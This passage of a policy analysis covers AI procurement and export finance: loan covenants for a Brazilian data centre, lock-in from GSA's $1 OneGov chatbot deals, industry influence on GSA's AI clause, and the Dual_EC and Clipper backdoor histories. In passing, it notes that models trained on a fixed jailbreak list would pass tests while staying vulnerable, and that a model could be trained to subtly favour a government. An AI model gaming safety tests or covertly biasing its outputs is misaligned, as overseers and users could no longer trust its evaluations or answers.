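Evidence from Africa suggests that competition can also weaken other lenders' terms. Hernandez (2017), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, found that from 1980 to 2013 the World Bank attached about 15% fewer conditions to its loans to African countries for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. Most of these conditions concerned economic policy, and the countries that attracted Chinese aid may have differed in other ways.

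A Brazilian data-centre company would have fewer alternatives than a dam builder, because Chinese manufacturers have few advanced chips to spare for export. But if the company needs only modest computing power, a Chinese supplier could offer a smaller system with an open model. An allied export credit agency could also undercut EXIM, since the Common Approaches contain no standard for AI models.

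### The borrowers who don't need the money

Coal plants and dams often depend on public finance, but the largest AI infrastructure companies mostly don't. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expected the big US cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone, and put the combined funding of DFC and EXIM at about $305 billion over six years. That figure includes the $43 billion DFC already had outstanding, which leaves about $262 billion for new support, and the agencies also have to fund mines, railways and power stations. EXIM's leaders have signalled that energy and minerals could take all of the bank's remaining capacity.

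Additionality is a bigger problem for AI than for most exports. A cloud company that can finance a data centre from its profits will accept a public loan only if the conditions are very easy to meet. A small operator in a risky market may accept demanding conditions because it has no other lender. The covenant then binds the small operator but not the cloud company, which has far more computing power and probably more dangerous models, but borrows privately or not at all.

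The law requires DFC to complement private capital rather than displace it, but the Center for Global Development doubts that many of its recent deals meet this standard. IFP suggests measuring additionality by crediting the government with a share of a data centre's computing power proportional to its share of the financing. This would prevent an agency from claiming credit for all of a $10 billion project after contributing $1, but it is a poor guide to what would have happened without public money. A small guarantee might persuade reluctant banks to lend, while a loan for half the cost might only replace money that banks would have provided.

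*Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2025) proposes concentrating scarce funds on "swing markets", countries where private companies may invest too little given the countries' strategic importance and economic potential. IFP's suggested priorities include Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. The CNAS paper would also require participating companies to follow national security safeguards, whose strictness would depend on which part of the AI system they supply.

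This proposal would give lenders more leverage per dollar, because their borrowers would need them, but it also carries more financial risk. Winter-Levy and Tawil point out in Just Security that the deals that most need government support are also the most likely to lack a sustainable business case. IFP cites a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya that had American and Kenyan government backing. Construction had reportedly not started more than a year after the announcement, partly because of weak demand. Chinese competition is also strongest in swing markets, so a lender that asks for too much there could lose the deal.

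### What an AI covenant could require

IFP has drafted terms that could make up much of the security side of a loan covenant, though it wrote them for Commerce's export packages. Companies would have to submit security plans, restrict the resale of hardware, record its location, and report any diversion of chips. BIS, the export-control bureau, could audit them at any time. IFP also suggests a "sovereign evaluations toolkit" that foreign customers could use to test American models themselves, for example for resistance to jailbreaks, with methods aligned with CAISI's.

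A lender could combine these ideas in a contract for the Brazilian data centre.

| The operator must | Evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Protect its hardware and any model weights it stores | Yearly attempts to break in | A security firm chosen by the lender |
| Know who rents its computing power | Customer records | The same firm, with spot checks by BIS |
| Keep the chips on site | Inventories and location checks | BIS |
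| Supply the agency only with models that have current safety tests | A report that names the model and version | CAISI or a Brazilian evaluator |
| Report serious incidents within a fixed time | Notices and system logs | The lender and the Brazilian agency |

In project finance, lenders commonly choose an independent engineer and have the borrower pay. Using this arrangement for security reviews would avoid one weakness of FedRAMP, where suppliers choose their own assessors. The security firm would still want repeat work from the lender, which may prefer not to hear that a completed deal has gone wrong. Publishing a summary of each review would make problems harder to hide.

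Testing models would be the hardest part, because the borrower runs the data center and may not have developed any of the models it hosts. The borrower could require a developer to supply test results before offering that developer's model to the social security agency. It would have much less control over a customer that rents computing power and brings its own model. IFP also recommends confidential computing, which protects a customer's data while a chip is processing it. This would reassure Brazilian agencies that worry about American access, but it could keep the borrower and its inspectors from seeing what a customer is running.

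The penalty should be small enough that the lender would be willing to use it. After four instalments, the company in the earlier example still owes $600 million. If it fell behind on its security duties, the lender could suspend the 1.5-point discount until the company caught up, which would cost the company $9 million over a full year. That would give the company good reason to fix the problem, and the lender wouldn't have to risk the project by demanding full repayment.

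The covenant would also need a way to update its required tests, since a test written in 2026 will be useless long before the loan ends. The contract could require whatever tests CAISI recommends at the time of testing, up to a fixed yearly cost. That limit would let the borrower estimate the cost before signing.

Even a well-designed covenant lasts only as long as the debt. EXIM can finance some exports with both civilian and military uses, and it monitors how buyers use them. GAO's *Export-Import Bank* (2026) reports that by August 2026 EXIM was monitoring none, because buyers had repaid all of those deals. Brazil's data centre could likewise still be running, with newer chips and more capable models, after its operator had repaid the debt and inspections had ended.

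## Lock-in and capture

Premise 6 is that governments can correct their mistakes. Lock-in can prevent this by making a correction too expensive, and so can capture, because the people with the most influence over a rule may benefit from its faults.

An agency can become locked in to a supplier, and a purchasing programme can become tied to an outdated technical requirement. A foreign buyer can become locked in to an exporter's systems and to any rules the exporter later attaches to them.

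### The $1 chatbots

In 2025 several AI companies offered their products to federal agencies for almost nothing through OneGov, GSA's programme for negotiating technology deals for the whole government. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1 per agency for a year, and Google charged $0.47. That August, Ask Sage, which sells a competing platform, filed protests arguing that the OpenAI and Anthropic deals broke pricing and competition rules and would lead to lock-in (Wakeman, 2025, *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*).

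GSA says agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. By May 2026 they had placed more than 120 orders, which gave about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). At a George Mason University webinar, Tillipman said that most people stay with the tool they have because switching is a hassle. In her view, behavioural lock-in had already happened, though the deals might not technically tie agencies to one product. The FAR warns agencies about suppliers that bid below cost and recover the money later.

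Suppose 2,000 staff at the benefits office have used one chatbot for a year. To switch, each would need ten hours, at $60 an hour, to rebuild saved projects and learn the new tool. With $300,000 of technical work, switching would cost $1.5 million. Over a three-year contract, the supplier could charge up to $500,000 a year more than an equally good rival before the office would save money by leaving. The supplier could also use this advantage to resist a safety condition. If it refused to report weakened guardrails, the office would leave only if it valued those reports at more than $500,000 a year.

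The offers came up for renewal in autumn 2026.

| Supplier | First-year price per agency | Extensions | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | None | 50% off usage until the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | One, to 31 October | 40% off usage |
| Google | $0.47 | Two, the latest to 28 February 2027 | None announced by mid-November |

These terms are milder than critics had feared. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires a minimum purchase, and OpenAI waived its $15 monthly fee per user (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Google's second extension postponed the question (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Competition among three similar products probably kept prices down. The renewals also gave the government a chance to add conditions, and GSA says its agreement with OpenAI incorporates the agency's AI terms.

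Agencies will now pay for what they use, and the research firm Gartner has warned that such bills are hard to predict (cited in Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). An agency also learns little about its future costs from a discount if the supplier can raise the underlying price.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) provides the clearest evidence of lock-in. Days before its $1 deal ended, HHS announced that it would pay Anthropic without an open competition to keep Claude running until it could hold one. Its notice said only Claude could meet its needs, such as chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) reports that Tillipman read this as an admission of dependence, since many chatbots can do those things.

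When HHS cut off employees' access to Claude after President Trump's ban on Anthropic, a worker at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. The FDA nonetheless began moving its own chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Google's Gemini. Evidently an agency can switch when ordered to, but with more disruption than it would choose to accept over a modest disagreement about terms.

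### Microsoft's free upgrades

A safety improvement can create lock-in. In 2021, after the SolarWinds attack and other breaches, the Biden administration asked technology companies to help secure the government. Microsoft promised $150 million in technical services. It also gave agencies up to a year's free use of the security features in its most expensive licence, the G5, and sent consultants to install them.

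Microsoft had tried for years to sell agencies the G5 licence, which cost nearly 60% more at retail than the G3 many of them used. Former salespeople told ProPublica that every Defense Department customer that accepted the trial offer, including all the military branches, paid for the G5 when the trial ended. The sales staff also advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' security products, which the G5 made redundant. Executives at two competitors, Trellix and Proofpoint, said they lost federal business.

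Microsoft replied that agencies were free to buy elsewhere and that they kept the upgrades because the upgrades worked well. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and one who gave his name now works for Trellix. Both accounts could be true. The government quickly got better security, but replacing Microsoft's products with better or cheaper ones also became harder.

Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares this episode with the OneGov deals, one of which builds on it. GSA (2025) announced that deal in September 2025, and it included free use of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for customers with the G5.

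### Rules that outlast the threat

For years many organisations made staff choose passwords with numbers and symbols and change them every few months. NIST encouraged such rules in 2003. Regular changes were supposed to limit how long a stolen password would work, but people often changed only a single character. In 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina showed that an attacker with someone's old password and a scrambled copy of the new one could work out the new one within seconds for about 41% of accounts.

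NIST reversed its advice in 2017. OMB did not tell agencies to drop both rules until January 2022, and then gave them another year.

An old requirement survives because several groups have reasons to keep it. Auditors know how to check it, and suppliers have already paid to meet it. Officials may get the blame for the next breach if they delete it, but nobody gets blamed for keeping it.

AI requirements could become outdated quickly. GSA's March draft required 30 days' notice before a material change to an AI system, which would suit software with scheduled releases. The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, objected in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* that cloud providers update models continuously. A contractor that gets a model from another company may not know about small changes.

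A fixed list of jailbreak prompts would be worse, because models trained on it would keep passing while attackers moved on to other methods.

### Dependence as the exporter's aim

In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick defended selling China chips several steps behind the best. He wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". The American AI Exports Program has the related aim of reducing other countries' reliance on AI from US adversaries (EconoTimes, *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia*, 2026). In this view, a foreign buyer's dependence is a benefit because it keeps Chinese suppliers out and gives the United States influence after the sale.

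Buyers have reason to worry about that influence. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after US sanctions. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source product from Germany. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the US government would never obtain French citizens' data. A year later, Commerce's directive to Anthropic led the company to cut off foreign customers within hours.

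This dependence could improve safety, because a supplier that can withdraw a model can enforce conditions on its use. But a foreign buyer has no say in those conditions. If the Commerce Department required a poor safety test for exported models, Brazil's social security agency could complain, but it couldn't change the test or easily stop using the models.

Open-weight models would make it easier to leave a supplier. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, made this argument in a July letter quoted in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). But nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, so the Brazilian agency would gain independence and the United States would lose a way to enforce safety conditions.

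### Who changed the GSA clause

Capture means shaping a rule in a way that harms the public, so a company that gets the wording it wanted has not captured the rule if the public also gained. GSA's AI clause can be roughly tested for capture because many of the comments on its drafts are public.

| Change to the clause | Who had asked for something similar | Did the public gain? |
|---|---|---|
| GSA dropped the ban on foreign components | Coalition for Government Procurement | Yes, because the ban would have excluded most modern AI products |
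| GSA narrowed the licence for "any lawful Government purpose" | Coalition for Government Procurement | Yes, because the draft threatened safeguards against dangerous uses |
| GSA cut most of the "unbiased AI principles" | The same coalition, and civil liberties groups | Yes, because officials could have used them for political ends |
| GSA limited flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data | Nvidia | Partly |
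| GSA capped what a supplier pays when an agency removes its system | Coalition for Government Procurement | Doubtful |

A change that resembles a comment may not have been caused by it, particularly when several groups wanted the same thing. For example, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, neither of which sells AI to the government, had joined a letter objecting to the "unbiased" wording.

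Nvidia had a clear commercial interest in the flow-down terms, since it publishes open models and sells the chips that run them. Its argument that duties should follow the data is reasonable for data protection, and agencies benefit from more choice of models. The argument is less convincing for safety, because the publisher is often best placed to know about a weakness in its model's guardrails.

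The cap on removal costs can also increase lock-in, because an agency that has to pay most of the cost of leaving a supplier is less likely to leave. The coalition argued that an unlimited bill would be unfair because a supplier can't control how heavily an agency relies on its product. The March draft had charged suppliers for removal only when they breached the "unbiased" principles, so the cap did little direct harm to safety. GSA could have kept a larger payment and applied it to suppliers that conceal weakened guardrails.

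Large companies did not get everything they wanted. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that a platform provider should not have to answer for models it doesn't control, but GSA issued it anyway. GSA also adopted a definition very similar to one that Tillipman, who had no product to sell, proposed. The clause shows a lot of industry influence but only limited evidence of capture.

### Favoured companies

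Established companies can benefit from a rule even if they had no part in writing it. FedRAMP's authorisation costs, for example, take a much larger share of a small supplier's profit than of a large one's. A requirement for expensive AI safety tests would have the same effect, and companies that had already passed them would have a reason to oppose cheaper tests.

The American AI Exports Program gives its 33 designated consortia a more direct advantage through faster export reviews and referrals for public finance. The first round required applicants to offer a complete package, which favoured large companies and their partners, but the new option of support for single deals should help smaller companies.

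Stan also mentions reports that the government plans to name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as AI "national champions". The title would add little to the export programme if it only helped the companies sell abroad. But if it also brought federal contracts or a role in writing safety tests, smaller developers would have to compete with companies that help set the rules.

Official favour could also weaken enforcement. Suppose American diplomats have spent a year promoting a consortium's model, and CAISI then finds that its safeguards are poor. Publishing the result would embarrass the government and might lose the country a sale. FedRAMP authorised Microsoft's GCC High despite serious doubts, partly because agencies already depended on it. A model the government had promoted would be even harder to refuse.

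### A suspected backdoor in a federal standard

The state can also distort a standard for its own purposes. Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved ways to generate random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones.

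The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. At each step it multiplies a secret number *s* by *Q* to produce its output, and by *P* to produce the next secret number. Normally, nobody can get from the output to the next secret. But suppose whoever chose the points knew a number *d* such that

*P* = *dQ*

They could then multiply the output by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

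The result gives them the next secret number, which lets them predict all the generator's later outputs. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in August 2007, without accusing the NSA of knowing *d*. NIST kept the generator in the standard, although it was also so much slower than the alternatives that few people had a technical reason to choose it.

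Government purchasing helped keep the Dual_EC random number generator in products. A supplier that wanted a FIPS 140 certificate for the generator had to use the elliptic-curve points suspected of enabling a backdoor. OpenSSL's developers included the generator because a sponsor had asked for everything in the standard, though it turned out not to work in their validated module. Reuters reported in 2013 that the security company RSA had made Dual_EC its default generator under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly including a backdoor.

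In September 2013, news organisations reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator and removed it from its recommendations in April 2014, more than six years after the public warning. The NSA has not confirmed that it knew *d*, though its former research director called the agency's continued support for the generator "regrettable".

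Others besides the original government could exploit the weakness. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC. Researchers showed that intruders had replaced *Q* with a point of their own, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic.

Shumow and Ferguson could find the problem because NIST had published the design. Outside researchers can't check the NSA's benchmark for frontier models in the same way because it is classified.

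### The Clipper chip

The NSA's earlier attempt to put a backdoor in encryption was public, and it failed. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of each chip's key. With legal authorisation, investigators could obtain both halves and listen to the calls.

The government adopted the Clipper chip as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, although almost all of the roughly 320 public comments opposed it. To create a market, the Justice Department ordered about 9,000 telephone devices from AT&T. Few other customers wanted them, because encryption software was available without a government key and foreign buyers had no reason to give Washington one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access.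 The government had effectively abandoned the plan by 1996.

Clipper failed for much the same reason as GOSIP, the government's network standard: customers disliked what the government was buying. Dual_EC spread further because it was one option in a technical document, and hardly any buyers knew which random-number generator their software used. Customers therefore offer some protection against a bad requirement, but only if they can see it. They would soon notice if a chatbot refused more requests, but a requirement to train models to subtly favour a government's interests would be much harder to detect.

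### Whether consensus bodies do better

ISO/IEC standards require a vote of national bodies, yet one published in 2005 included the Dual_EC generator, a year before NIST published its own standard. The experience with Dual_EC made other countries more cautious. In 2018 ISO experts declined to add two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, to an encryption standard after delegates from several allied countries objected. Nobody had shown that the ciphers contained a backdoor, so the vote may have rejected sound technology, but a single government could not force them through.

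Companies can find these standards bodies easier to influence. In 2007, when Microsoft wanted ISO/IEC to adopt its document format, a Microsoft employee in Sweden offered business partners marketing support if they joined the national committee and voted yes. The Swedish standards body annulled its vote, officially because one participant had voted twice. ISO/IEC approved the format the next year.

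AI standards committees also depend heavily on industry. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 members of the joint CEN-CENELEC committee on AI came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Large firms can pay experts to attend meetings for years, and they often employ the people who know most about the technology.

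A purchasing agency can overrule such firms, as GSA did with Palantir, but it can also overrule everyone else, and other countries have no vote in its decisions. Consensus bodies are therefore better protected against control by a single government, although a purchasing agency at its best can better resist a well-funded industry.

### Remedies

Expiry dates force officials to review rules. The executive order behind the FAR rewrite asked officials to consider a four-year expiry date, with the option to renew, for provisions that no statute requires. Four years is far too long for a list of AI tests, which probably needs review every six months, but may be reasonable for a duty to report weakened guardrails. A deadline achieves little if officials don't prepare for it. HHS knew when its $1 deal would end and still had no competition ready. A useful safety duty could also lapse because nobody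 had time to renew it, so the old text should stay in force for a few months while officials decide.

Stating requirements as outcomes lets suppliers change their methods. A contract could require that no more than 1% of new jailbreak attempts succeed, instead of requiring a particular filter. The Coalition for Government Procurement wants outcome-based terms partly because AI changes so quickly. Such terms work well when evaluators can measure the outcome and keep supplying new attempts. Contracts would still need to require specific precautions against rare disasters, because a developer can't show that its model causes fewer than one catastrophe a century.

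A stronger remedy is to accredit several assessors and let the buyer choose and pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar idea on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. For about half of 473 factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from who paid. A government buyer may also want a particular supplier to pass, and random assignment would help prevent that from influencing the assessment if there were enough qualified assessors.

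Published reasons make influence easier to see. GSA could list each change to its clause, who requested it, and why the agency agreed. It should also explain where any unusual choice in a technical requirement came from. If NIST had insisted on a public, repeatable method for choosing *P* and *Q*, the NSA could not easily have picked points with a known *d*. Officials can still write misleading reasons, but publishing them gives critics and courts something specific to challenge.

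Data portability makes it cheaper to change supplier. *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (Washington Technology, 2026) describes an industry group's proposal to let agencies run many models through common systems and move their data and workloads between them. In the benefits office example, if portable files cut the time each employee needs from ten hours to four, the cost of switching would fall from $1.5 million to $780,000. Staff would still have habits to unlearn, so the office might also regularly use a second chatbot for a small share of its work, so that it knows before negotiating whether it could leave its main supplier.

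An agency could act early by writing its own contract clause and plan to replace it with a consensus standard that has had wider review. Circular A-119 already points agencies towards consensus standards, and the clause could name the committee whose work might replace it. Automatic replacement would be risky, because the committee might finish late or agree on something weaker. Instead, the agency could publish a comparison of the clause and the standard within six months of the standard's release, then adopt the standard or explain what it lacks. Before the committee votes, the agency could also give it test results and records of failures as evidence from real use.
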